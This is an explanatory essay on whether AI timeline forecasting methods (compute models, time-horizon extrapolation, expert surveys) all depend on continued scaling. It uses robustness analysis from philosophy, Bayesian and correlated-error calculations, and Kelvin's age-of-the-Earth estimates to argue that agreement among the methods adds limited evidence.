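# Do AI Timeline Methods All Depend on Continued Scaling?

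## The forecasting methods and the claim that they share a premise

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do any job that a person can do at a computer. Forecasters usually express a timeline as a probability distribution over dates. They use three main methods. Some estimate how much computing an AI at that level would need and when somebody will be able to pay for it. Some plot the test results of past AI models and extend the curve. Others survey AI researchers or crowds of practised forecasters.

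The forecasting methods often give similar dates, but this agreement may not justify the extra confidence people tend to take from it. Computing power and AI ability have both grown quickly and fairly steadily for years, and each method may depend on that growth continuing. If so, the methods have a shared premise, which is an assumption that several methods need and that can make them all fail if it is false.

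### Three families of method

Compute-based models start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. If ten thousand chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, the training compute is 10²⁶ operations. The forecaster estimates how much training compute the target ability requires and projects how much developers will be able to afford each year. Together these give the probability that developers can afford the required amount by a given year. One example is the *Direct Approach Interactive Model* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its four parts are the compute requirement, algorithmic progress, investment in training, and the availability and cost of computing. On its default settings, it gives a high chance that AI with dramatic effects on science and economic growth will exist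 by 2050.

Such models rely on the scaling law, a measured relationship between the resources used to train an AI model and its performance. Suppose a model's error rate falls by a tenth whenever training compute rises tenfold. A model with a 20% error rate at 10²⁵ operations will then have an 18% error rate at 10²⁶ and 16.2% at 10²⁷. Each step requires ten times as much compute as the last, so steady improvement on this pattern requires compute to grow exponentially.

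Developers also get more out of each operation. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less training compute: if methods improve threefold in a year, an ability that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations takes 3 × 10²⁵ a year later. Multiplying training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year gives effective compute. When training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold in one year and 144-fold in two. (Research compute is a separate quantity. It is the computing that a company spends on experiments to find better methods, as distinct from the training run of a model it releases.)

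A second family of methods extrapolates benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Forecasters fit a curve to models' scores and release dates, then estimate when it will cross a chosen level. Because percentage scores stop at 100 and new models now reach the top of individual benchmarks quickly, forecasters look for measures with more room for improvement. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The best known is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

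Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group METR, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled people on the great majority of them, and ran models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same set. The 50% time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. A working month is 167 hours, about six and a half doublings beyond o3, so continuing the trend from April 2025 gives a one-month horizon in early 2029. The paper's fuller extrapolation, which also does not use compute as an input, put the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

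The time horizon is a rough measure of task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

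Surveys and crowd forecasts combine people's judgements into a single probability distribution. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast from the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that the researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% in a single year. Respondents to such a survey do not have to explain how they reached their answers.

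That 2047 date is a median forecast, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone who gives 20% to the years before 2030, 30% to 2030 through 2034 and 50% to everything later (or never) has a median at the end of 2034. A median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. *Broad Timelines* cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent proponent of short timelines, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Two forecasters can therefore share a median and disagree widely about the rest of the forecast, but people who report that timelines agree nearly always mean that the medians do.

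### From agreement to a shared premise

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave an early and influential example of drawing on several methods in *AI Timelines*, published in 2021. Its table of "forecasting angles" includes a survey of AI researchers, which gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, and a compute-based model anchored on the human brain, which gave about 50% by 2055. Karnofsky's own estimate was about 50% by 2060, and he cited its closeness to the researchers' answers as some reassurance. But another estimate in the table, based only on how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much they had invested, gave 13% by 2060.

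In a more recent case, the forecasts that agreed all came from a single model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They started separately from time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The resulting dates were surprisingly close to each other, which they called "a somewhat encouraging sign about the robustness of our forecasts". But each starting point sets only one number, the effective compute at which an Automated Coder arrives. The rest of the model, including how fast effective compute grows, stays the same.

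The assumed growth rate that the methods share can have a large effect on their dates. Suppose that effective compute now stands at 10²⁸ operations and that two methods give requirements of 10³⁰ and 4 × 10³⁰. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, this fourfold disagreement puts their dates only seven months apart, at 1.9 and 2.4 years from now. If it grows twofold a year, the dates move to 6.6 and 8.6 years from now. The slower growth delays both dates by about five years or more, and the same disagreement now separates them by two years.

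The argument that this possibility is general has four steps:

1. Agreement between methods adds evidence only if the methods could fail separately.
2. Each method gives the right date only if scaling continues.
3. The continued scaling that each method needs is the same in every case.
4. So one trend break, meaning a lasting change, up or down, in the growth rate that a forecast extrapolates, would make all of them wrong together.

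If all this holds, somebody who has seen one method's date learns little from hearing that the others match it.

The first step of the argument, that each method needs continued scaling, is the least controversial, but it is better treated as a matter of degree, because methods that could fail partly independently still partly support each other. The claim is also more plausible for some methods than others. It is nearly true by definition for compute-based models, and Epoch AI makes its own result conditional on current trends in algorithms and compute continuing. It needs more argument for time horizons, because the forecaster only extends a line through test results. Kwa and colleagues did say that limits on compute could slow their trend, partly offset by better algorithms. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that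 it would slow once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model delays the arrival of a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. This result depends on an assumption that critics would dispute, that computing for experiments, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that this assumption rules out a runaway in which automated researchers improve AI without needing more chips. It is even harder to tell whether survey forecasts depend on continued scaling, because respondents may have any reason for their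 answers, or no particular reason.

The argument depends mostly on the easily overlooked claim that the methods share the same premise. One forecaster may need chip production to keep rising, while another needs only that researchers keep having ideas. If "scaling" covers both, the argument relies on an ambiguous word, and a change that undermines one forecast might not undermine the other.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as a wrong forecast. A slowdown that starts in 2029 would not affect a correct forecast for 2027. A wide distribution also already assigns some probability to slow progress. In August 2026, for example, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but his 90th percentile was October 2070. Those forecasts were conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible, so a slowdown caused by a treaty or law would not count against them.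 The argument applies most strongly to medians and to dates far enough ahead that a slowdown could come first.

A break in the trend can also shorten timelines. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), several simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for AI that could replace a company's human researchers. The main change since August was a report in which METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive of the team's August models had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of that size by November, and every author's forecast moved earlier.

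### What it takes for scaling to continue

"Scaling continues" combines four conditions: compute keeps growing, more compute keeps improving ability, algorithms keep improving, and measured ability keeps carrying over to real work. Any one could fail while the others hold. To see how they differ, suppose a forecaster expects AI to take over an accountant's whole job once effective compute has risen another thousandfold. At the growth rates used above, fourfold a year for training compute and threefold a year for algorithms, that takes 2.8 years.

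Suppose first that compute stops growing because electricity companies refuse to connect new data centres, so the largest training run stays the same size. Bigger models would still be better if anyone could train them, researchers still find better methods, and models with good test results still tend to do good work. Better algorithms alone now raise effective compute threefold a year, so the thousandfold rise takes 6.3 years. The forecast outcome still happens, but three and a half years later than predicted.

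Chips could also keep arriving on schedule while larger models stop improving, perhaps because the models have already learned all that the available data can teach them. A company might train one model with ten times the compute of its predecessor and another with a hundred times, and find that both score the same as the old one. Effective compute would still reach the forecaster's target after 2.8 years, but no AI accountant would appear. Better algorithms would not help, because algorithmic progress in the sense defined above makes a given ability cheaper to reach, so the company would reach the same plateau for less money.

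Researchers could also run out of ideas for using compute more efficiently. Data centres would still multiply and each larger model would still beat the last, but training with 10²⁶ operations in 2031 would produce a model no more capable than it did in 2028. Effective compute would grow only fourfold a year, and the wait for the AI accountant would lengthen to five years. This is a milder failure than the plateau, because a company could recover some of the lost time by buying chips faster.

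The remaining case is the hardest to spot because every chart stays on trend. Training runs grow, scores rise, and the time horizon passes a month on the predicted day. Suppose an accounting firm then gives the new model its books. The figures pass every automatic check, but the model does not call the client about an odd invoice and has no information about last year's dispute with the tax office. The firm keeps its accountants, even though the benchmark extrapolation was correct.

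The evidence on this last point is mixed. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and allow automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that performance on those tasks had improved at a similar rate. This suggests a delay more than a barrier, although even their messier tasks were tidier than most jobs.

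*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a METR update that added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. This result covers one kind of task at one time, and models could still improve rapidly from a low starting point. But a forecast based on automatically scored tasks would miss this sort of gap.

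In practice, several conditions may fail together. Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as dependent on research compute, so a halt in chip supply would gradually slow the search for better methods too, and the 6.3 years in the example would be too optimistic. Somebody who thinks that AI can take over the research itself, using the chips already in place, would expect algorithms to improve fast enough to fill the gap. If methods improved twelvefold a year on a fixed stock of chips, the accountant would still arrive after 2.8 years, as first forecast. Whether one failed condition would undermine every method therefore depends on which conditions each method needs and how much those conditions depend on one another.

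### Other reasons why forecasts agree

Forecasts can also converge for two other reasons, even if every method has a different premise. First, forecasters know and read one another. In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo adopted a longer doubling time for AI's speed-up of programmers, partly out of deference to two colleagues whose judgement he respects. Second, modellers may tune uncertain parameters to fit views they already hold. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead illustrates this risk. In it, Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

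## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Biologists in the 1960s had a problem much like the one facing anyone who compares AI timelines. None of their models was accurate, several gave the same result, and it was hard to tell whether that result reflected nature or a simplification the models shared. One response was to check whether models with different assumptions also gave the result, which philosophers call robustness analysis. Their long dispute about it concerns the first step of the argument above, that agreement adds evidence only if the methods could fail separately.

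### Levins and the "intersection of independent lies"

Levins (1966) explained in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of several interacting species might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Biologists therefore simplify, but then they cannot be sure whether a result follows from the essentials of a model or from the simplifications. Levins proposed using several models with different simplifications but a common biological assumption. If they all led to similar results, he called the result a robust theorem. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", a phrase philosophers have quoted ever since.

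Levins's main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. One model allowed only distinct environments and another allowed a continuous range, and both gave this result. But both also assumed that populations tend towards the best available state, and ignored genetics. He therefore added a third model, with a single gene in two variants, to see whether it gave the same result.

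Levins also gave an example of agreement that he did not trust. The logistic equation, a standard model in which a population grows towards a limit set by its environment, implies that species with a high growth rate have smaller populations on average. So does a quite different set of equations for many species of predator and prey. Levins traced both results to the way a high growth rate, in each model, speeds a population's recovery when it is small but also speeds its crash when it is too large. Nobody had intended the growth rate to include the second effect, which may not occur in real populations. So the paper that introduced robustness analysis already contained a case of agreement produced by a shared assumption. Levins found that assumption by examining how the models worked, since counting the models that agreed would not have revealed it.

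### Orzack and Sober's objection, and the replies

*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) treats agreement between models as a question of logic. If several models each imply a result R, and we know that at least one of them is true, then R is true. If we know that all of them are false, their agreement is no evidence for R, because false models can imply false results. If we do not know whether any of them is true, their agreement does not establish R either. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) adds that scientists use robustness analysis when they know that every model is a simplification and therefore false, so by this logic the agreement they find is no evidence for the result.

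Orzack and Sober also objected to the word "independent". Levins wanted models that share a biological assumption, so they cannot be independent. If the shared assumption produces the result in one model, we should expect the same result in the next. Requiring logical independence, meaning that the truth of one model implies nothing about the truth of another, would not help either. A model in which animals mate at random and a model in which like mates with like fail that test because they cannot both be true, yet a biologist would want to compare them. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, argues that this was Orzack and Sober's main point and that the best-known replies missed it by concentrating on the role of data.

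Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a useful model is partly true, so it makes little sense to sort whole models into true and false. Let C be the core that all the models share, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the parts that vary. Suppose C implies a result R when combined with any one of the V's. If the V's cover every possibility, R follows from C alone. If they cover a wide range of plausible possibilities, a biologist has good reason to think that C usually leads to R. This does not show that R is true. Levins claimed strong support for R only where we are also confident that C is true.

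Weisberg reaches a similar conclusion through an example. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is *rb/m*, where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators and *b* is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*. If *b* is 0.1 and the pesticide changes *r* from 1 to 0.8 and *m* from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio falls from 0.2 to 0.11, so the pesticide helps the prey relative to the predators. The effect remains when modellers limit the number of prey that the habitat can support, and again when they let predators become full.

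Weisberg then looks for the structure that produces the effect in all these models, and states the robust theorem as a conditional. If the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey, then, other things being equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators. To apply this to a particular field, a biologist must still show that the structure exists there and that nothing else interferes.

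Philosophers disagree about how much of Levins's original claim holds. Plutynski (2004), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, calls robustness analysis a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough". Weisberg thinks it identifies theorems without confirming them, and that we trust them because the same mathematics has successfully described populations in the past. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* requires modellers to show that a result does not depend on any false assumption in the whole family of models before they believe the result itself.

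For AI timelines, C is continued scaling, the V's are the differences between the methods, and R is the arrival of some level of AI by some year. On Levins's account, agreement between the methods supports the claim that AI will reach that level by that year if scaling continues, but other evidence is needed to show that scaling will continue.

### Coincidence and rival explanations

A broader defence of robustness is that several methods are unlikely to all go wrong at once. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) opens with a passage by the philosopher Charles Peirce, who wanted reasoning to resemble a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach 2018) sets out Wimsatt's arithmetic. If *n* methods each fail with probability *p*, and they fail independently,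 the probability that they all fail is *pⁿ*. For three methods that each fail 30% of the time, that is 2.7%.

The figure changes greatly if the methods share even one source of failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance of something that makes all three fail, and that otherwise each fails independently 22% of the time. Each method still fails 30% of the time overall. But the chance that all three fail together is now 11%, about four times as high, and adding more methods cannot bring it below 10%.

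Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, questions whether the appeal to coincidence works for models at all. It clearly works for bathroom scales. If scales from several manufacturers all show that someone weighs 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all faulty in the same way, and the person's weight explains the readings because it causes them. Models are not measuring instruments, so the truth of their shared result does not cause them to agree. This seems even clearer for forecasts, since the date on which AI reaches some level cannot affect anything today. If timelines agree because they are right, each must reflect present facts that will also determine the date, such as how fast AI is improving and how far it has to go.

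Climate projections are a closer comparison, because they too concern a future nobody can yet observe. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) looked for conditions under which agreement would make a prediction likely to be true, justify much greater confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure. One sufficient condition would be having good reason to think that at least one model in the set is adequate for the question. Parker concluded that climate models at the time did not meet the conditions and called the findings "disappointing". According to Dethier, a philosopher who studies these groups of models, the apparent consensus in the literature is that their agreement does not significantly confirm claims about the future climate. Dethier thinks the problem lies in using agreement as evidence, and expects other ways of using the same models to be more informative. Similarly,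 a good compute-based model of AI progress could be strong evidence by itself, even if agreement with a second method adds little.

Schupbach thinks that the search for independence is a mistake. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains suspended in water kept moving. He tried other plants to test whether the motion was peculiar to that species. He then tried powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, to test whether it was due to a life force in organic matter, and they moved too. These experiments were far from independent, since they shared most of their conditions and a fault in the method of suspending the particles could have spoiled all of them. They were still good evidence, because each would probably have turned out differently if a particular rival explanation had been true. On this account, a new method helps if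 we would expect it to agree with the others if the hypothesis is true, and to disagree if some rival that hasn't yet been ruled out is true.

Timeline forecasts might agree because their dates are about right, or only because every forecaster has projected the same growth. Suppose I give these two explanations even odds. A new extrapolation that assumes the same growth would match the other forecasts with probability 0.9 under either explanation, so a match should not change my odds. A method that doesn't use the growth trend might match with probability 0.9 if the dates are right and 0.2 if the shared trend explains the agreement. A match would then raise my confidence that the dates are right from 50% to 82%. How different two methods look matters little here. Rerunning one model with much slower growth in compute, and changing nothing else, could be more informative than adding a survey,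 because it would show directly how much the model's date depends on the shared assumption.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for a large class of models. The movement of molecules explains why pollen moves, but a fact about the world does not by itself explain why a model yields the matching result. The hypothesis must therefore also include the claim that the models are suited to detecting that fact, and not by luck. If two models make incompatible assumptions and the differences matter to the result, at most one of them can be suited to the task, so the hypothesis is false from the start. If the differences do not matter, the models were bound to agree, and their agreement rules nothing out.

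Harris illustrates this with a detective who questions people in two rooms. In Room A, exactly one person saw the murder, and the detective does not know who. If everybody there names the same suspect without having colluded, their agreement is good evidence, because the witness must be among them. In Room B, either everybody saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. Once the detective has heard one person, the other answers add no evidence. Harris counts Room A against Schupbach's account, which cannot explain why the agreement there helps.

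AI timeline methods disagree on some assumptions and share others. If forecasters use conflicting theories of how AI improves, and one of those theories is probably right, their agreement is some evidence even though nobody knows which theory it is. But if every theory needs scaling to continue, they are all right or all wrong on that point. A calculation can treat these two parts separately.

### A Bayesian example

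Let S be the claim that scaling continues until 2035, with a probability of 0.7. Let H* be the claim that AGI arrives by 2035 if scaling continues, with a probability of 0.5. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and here means AI that can do any job that a person can do at a computer.) H* is in effect a claim about how much more scaling AGI needs, so the example treats it as independent of S. If scaling does not continue, AGI arrives by 2035 with probability 0.1, whether or not H* is true. The probability of arrival before consulting any method is therefore:

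0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38

Suppose three forecasting methods each give a yes or no answer on arrival by 2035. All three assume continued scaling, so their answers are evidence only about H*. Each method answers yes with probability 0.8 if H* is true and 0.3 if it is false. Once we know whether H* is true, one method's answer gives no information about another's.

By Bayes' rule, one yes raises the probability of H* to:

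(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

The probability of arrival becomes 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.03 = 0.54. After two yes answers, the probability of H* is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) = 0.88 and the probability of arrival is 0.64. After three, they are 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027) = 0.95 and 0.69. More yes answers cannot raise the probability of arrival above 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, its value if H* were certain.

Three yes answers multiply the odds of arrival by 3.7, and even an unlimited number would multiply them by only 4.4. Somebody who overlooked S might wrongly treat the three answers as independent evidence about arrival itself. They would then multiply the prior odds of 0.61 (0.38 to 0.62) by 0.8/0.3 for each yes, or by 19 in total. That would give odds of 11.6 to 1, a probability of 0.92.

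| Yes answers | Probability of H* | Probability of arrival by 2035 | Arrival, if S is overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The probability of arrival has no floor as restrictive as its ceiling. Three no answers would cut it to 0.05, because early arrival nearly always requires both S and H*, and strong evidence against either one makes it unlikely. So in this example, agreement that AGI will not arrive by 2035 is stronger evidence than agreement that it will.

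A fourth yes from a method of the same kind raises the probability of arrival only from 0.69 to 0.72, less than other kinds of evidence could. Evidence that increased the probability of S from 0.7 to 0.8, perhaps about electricity supply or chip factories, would bring the probability of arrival to 0.78. A yes from a method that did not depend on S would bring it to 0.86, assuming the same 0.8 chance of a yes given arrival and 0.3 otherwise.

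The example treats scaling as something that either continues or stops, but growth might only halve. It also assumes that H* makes no difference once scaling has stopped, though AGI would presumably be easier to reach without further scaling if it needs little of it. If the 0.1 became 0.18 when H* is true and 0.02 when it is false, the ceiling would rise slightly, to 0.75. Trend breaks that speed up progress could raise it more, because they also make S false if S means that growth continues at its present rate. If such breaks were likely enough to raise the probability of arrival without S to 0.4, the ceiling would be 0.82.

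The answers might also be evidence about S. Another year of rising benchmark scores is some evidence that scaling still works, and a forecaster who counted it could end up above 0.73. But forecasters read one another's work, so three yes answers may be weaker evidence than the example assumes, even about H*. Some published timelines already allow for a slowdown, so multiplying those by 0.7 would count the same doubt twice.

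### Estimates with correlated errors

Most timelines give dates, and for numerical estimates there is an older result about shared error. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how much a decision maker can learn from sources whose errors tend to go together. Take *n* equally precise estimates, each with error variance σ² (the average squared error), and let every pair of errors have correlation *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are always identical. The average of the estimates has this error variance:

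σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *k* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the correlated ones are worth:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 3/2.2, or 1.36, independent ones. If a single estimate is typically wrong by six years, averaging three independent estimates would reduce the error to three and a half years, but averaging these three reduces it only to about five. Ten estimates with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.56 independent ones, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than one divided by the correlation, which here is 1.67. Clemen and Winkler found that such upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that in many cases consulting many experts is not worthwhile,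 though it adds that how much experts agree varies a lot between fields.

This limit arises because each error has two parts, one shared by all the estimates and one specific to each. Averaging gradually removes the specific part but leaves the shared part unchanged. The Bayesian ceiling arises instead because none of the methods' answers is evidence about S. In that example the methods share no error about H*, and enough of them would settle it completely, but the ceiling would remain.

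The two limits also affect a forecast differently. The formula describes a limit on precision. More estimates cannot narrow the range of dates much, and in the usual version the shared error is as likely to make the dates too early as too late. A failed premise usually moves all the dates in one direction, possibly by decades. A forecaster who had fitted a bell curve to the ordinary errors of past forecasts might have thought such a large error almost impossible.

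For the same reason, it would be risky to estimate *r* from forecasters' track records. If scaling has continued throughout the period on record, their past errors contain no information about how the methods would fail without it. Three methods could make unrelated errors for ten years, so that the formula counted them as three full estimates, and then all be wrong together in the eleventh. (Calculations of the age of the Earth in Lord Kelvin's time failed together because of assumptions that they shared.)

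Both limits can apply at once. If the three yes answers in the Bayesian example came from forecasters who influence one another, and counted as only 1.36 independent answers, the probability of H* would be about 0.79 instead of 0.95, and the probability of arrival would be about 0.58 instead of 0.69. The lower figures are rough, because the formula that gives 1.36 is meant for numerical estimates.

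### What agreement supports under a shared premise

Three yes answers raised H* from 0.5 to 0.95, so the agreement was informative about what happens if scaling continues. Sometimes that is all people need to know. A government deciding what to do if scaling continues until 2035 can plan on a 95% chance of AGI in that scenario, even if it doubts that scaling will last that long. Likewise, when Lifland and colleagues reached similar dates from three starting points within one model, the agreement supported their estimate of the effective compute required, assuming the model's growth rates were right.

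Agreement also changes which questions are worth investigating next. Before any of the methods were applied, the chance that AGI would not arrive by 2035 was 62%, and scenarios in which scaling stopped made up 44% of that chance. After three yes answers, the chance of no arrival is 31%, and those scenarios make up 89% of it. A forecaster would then learn much more from studying whether scaling will continue than from making a fourth forecast that assumes it will.

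The conditional has to include everything the methods share, and this determines how low the ceiling is. Suppose each of the four conditions of continued scaling holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If every method needs all four, the shared premise has a probability of 0.66 and the ceiling is 0.69. If growing compute is the only condition they all need, the shared premise has a probability of 0.9 and the ceiling is 0.91.

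## Past estimates that agreed and were wrong

In the second half of the nineteenth century, several different calculations put the age of the Earth at around 100 million years, but it is about 4.5 billion. A century later, American electricity companies planned for demand to keep growing by about 7% a year, but it grew by about 2%. Anybody who doubts that agreement between AI timelines means much could cite either case, but the electricity forecasts shared one premise, whereas the age estimates failed for several different reasons.

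### Thomson's cooling Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, knew from mines and boreholes that rock gets hotter with depth. Thomson (1862), in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, assumed that the Earth had solidified at a single high temperature and had lost heat through its surface ever since. In a young Earth, only a thin outer layer would have had time to cool, so the temperature would rise steeply with depth. The rise would become gentler as the cooled layer thickened. Thomson could therefore use the present rise in temperature with depth to estimate the time since cooling began.

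The calculation needs three inputs. For the starting temperature, Thomson took the melting point of rock as 7,000 °F above that of the surface. For the present increase with depth, he took 1 °F per 50 feet. The third input is the rate at which heat spreads through rock, which he put at 400 square feet a year. At 1 °F per 50 feet, it takes 350,000 feet (about 66 miles) to climb 7,000 °F, and Fourier's theory of heat converts that depth into an age:

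350,000² / (π × 400) = 97.5 million years

Thomson gave the result as 98 million years. Because the depth is squared, modest changes in the inputs make a large difference. A melting point of 10,000 °F gives 200 million years. Reported temperature increases ranged from 1 °F per 15 feet to 1 °F per 110 feet, which alone would move the answer from 9 million to over 470 million years. Thomson also admitted knowing little about how very hot rock conducts heat, and concluded that the Earth had probably solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago.

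### Four other estimates

In the same year Thomson estimated the age of the Sun. The only plausible source of its energy then known was the heat produced when gravity pulled its matter together. He divided that heat by the rate at which the Sun gives it off and got an upper limit of about 100 million years. Scientific American's *The Age of the Earth* quotes his caveat that the Sun would fade "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation".

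Thomson's remaining argument was based on the tides, which gradually slow the Earth's rotation. If the Earth had solidified while spinning much faster, it would have a bigger bulge at the equator. Since the bulge roughly matches the Earth's present speed, Thomson argued that the planet could not have solidified extremely long ago, which gave only an upper limit on its age.

Geologists estimated how long layers of sediment took to form by dividing their total thickness by the rate at which they build up. Geikie (1902), a leading Scottish geologist, thought the geological evidence indicated that the oldest layers began to form probably not much less than 100 million years ago. In 1899 the Irish physicist John Joly applied the same reasoning to the sea, dividing the salt in it by the amount that rivers add each year. He got 89 million years, according to *Radiometric Dating*, a page on the educational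 website TalkOrigins.

| Estimate | Result (years) | Main premises | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling of the Earth | 98 million (range 20–400 million) | Rigid, uniform Earth; no unknown source of heat | Heat also moves by the slow flow of rock |
| Energy of the Sun | At most about 100 million | No unknown source of energy | Nuclear fusion powers the Sun |
| Tides | Upper limit only | Rigid Earth that keeps its original shape | The Earth's shape adjusts as it slows |
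| Sediment | About 100 million | Steady rates; a nearly complete record | Rates vary and much rock has gone |
| Salt in the sea | 89 million | Steady rates; salt stays in the sea | Salt also leaves the sea |

The cooling and solar estimates both assume there is no unknown source of energy, the cooling and tidal estimates both need a rigid Earth, and the two geological estimates both need steady rates. But none of these premises is common to all five.

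### Did radioactivity overthrow them all?

The failure of Thomson's calculation is usually explained by a single omission: he didn't know that radioactivity heats the Earth. Physicists discovered radioactivity in 1896, and in 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed that it releases heat. If this explanation were right, the case would be an almost perfect warning about shared premises, at least for the two estimates that ruled out unknown sources of energy.

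The geophysicists England, Molnar and Richter (2007), in *John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth*, added the heat from radioactive decay, which Thomson had left out, to his calculation. The estimated age hardly changed. Radioactive decay inside the Earth now releases about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 40 milliwatts per square metre of the surface, where the measured flow is 40 to 80. But most of this heat arises far down, and conduction is so slow that in 100 million years it can bring heat to the surface only from the outermost 100 kilometres or so. If radioactive material is spread evenly through the mantle, the thick layer of rock below the crust, those 100 kilometres contribute only about 2 milliwatts per square metre. Even with modern values for its inputs, Thomson's method gives 24 to 96 million years.

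John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Thomson's, had found the real mistake in 1894, before anybody knew about radioactivity. He published it in 1895 after failing to persuade Thomson in private. Perry accepted the arithmetic but questioned the assumption that heat crosses the whole Earth by conduction through rigid rock. If only an outer shell is rigid and the material underneath slowly churns, the churning keeps bringing heat from the deep interior to the base of the shell. The steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface can then last far longer.

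With the values that England and colleagues use, a shell 50 kilometres thick initially lets through 78 milliwatts of heat per square metre. The flow takes more than two billion years to fall to 40, so measurements of the present flow are consistent with any age up to about two billion years. Later models of the churning have confirmed Perry's reasoning. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, agrees that this was the main error, and adds that dividing the Earth's total heat by its rate of loss would have given an age of around 10 billion years.

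Radioactivity did matter in another way, because it let geologists date rocks. Within a few years, measurements of radioactive decay had raised the estimated age of the Earth to two billion years. They showed that Thomson's answer was wrong, which is probably why people assumed that radioactive heat also explained his error.

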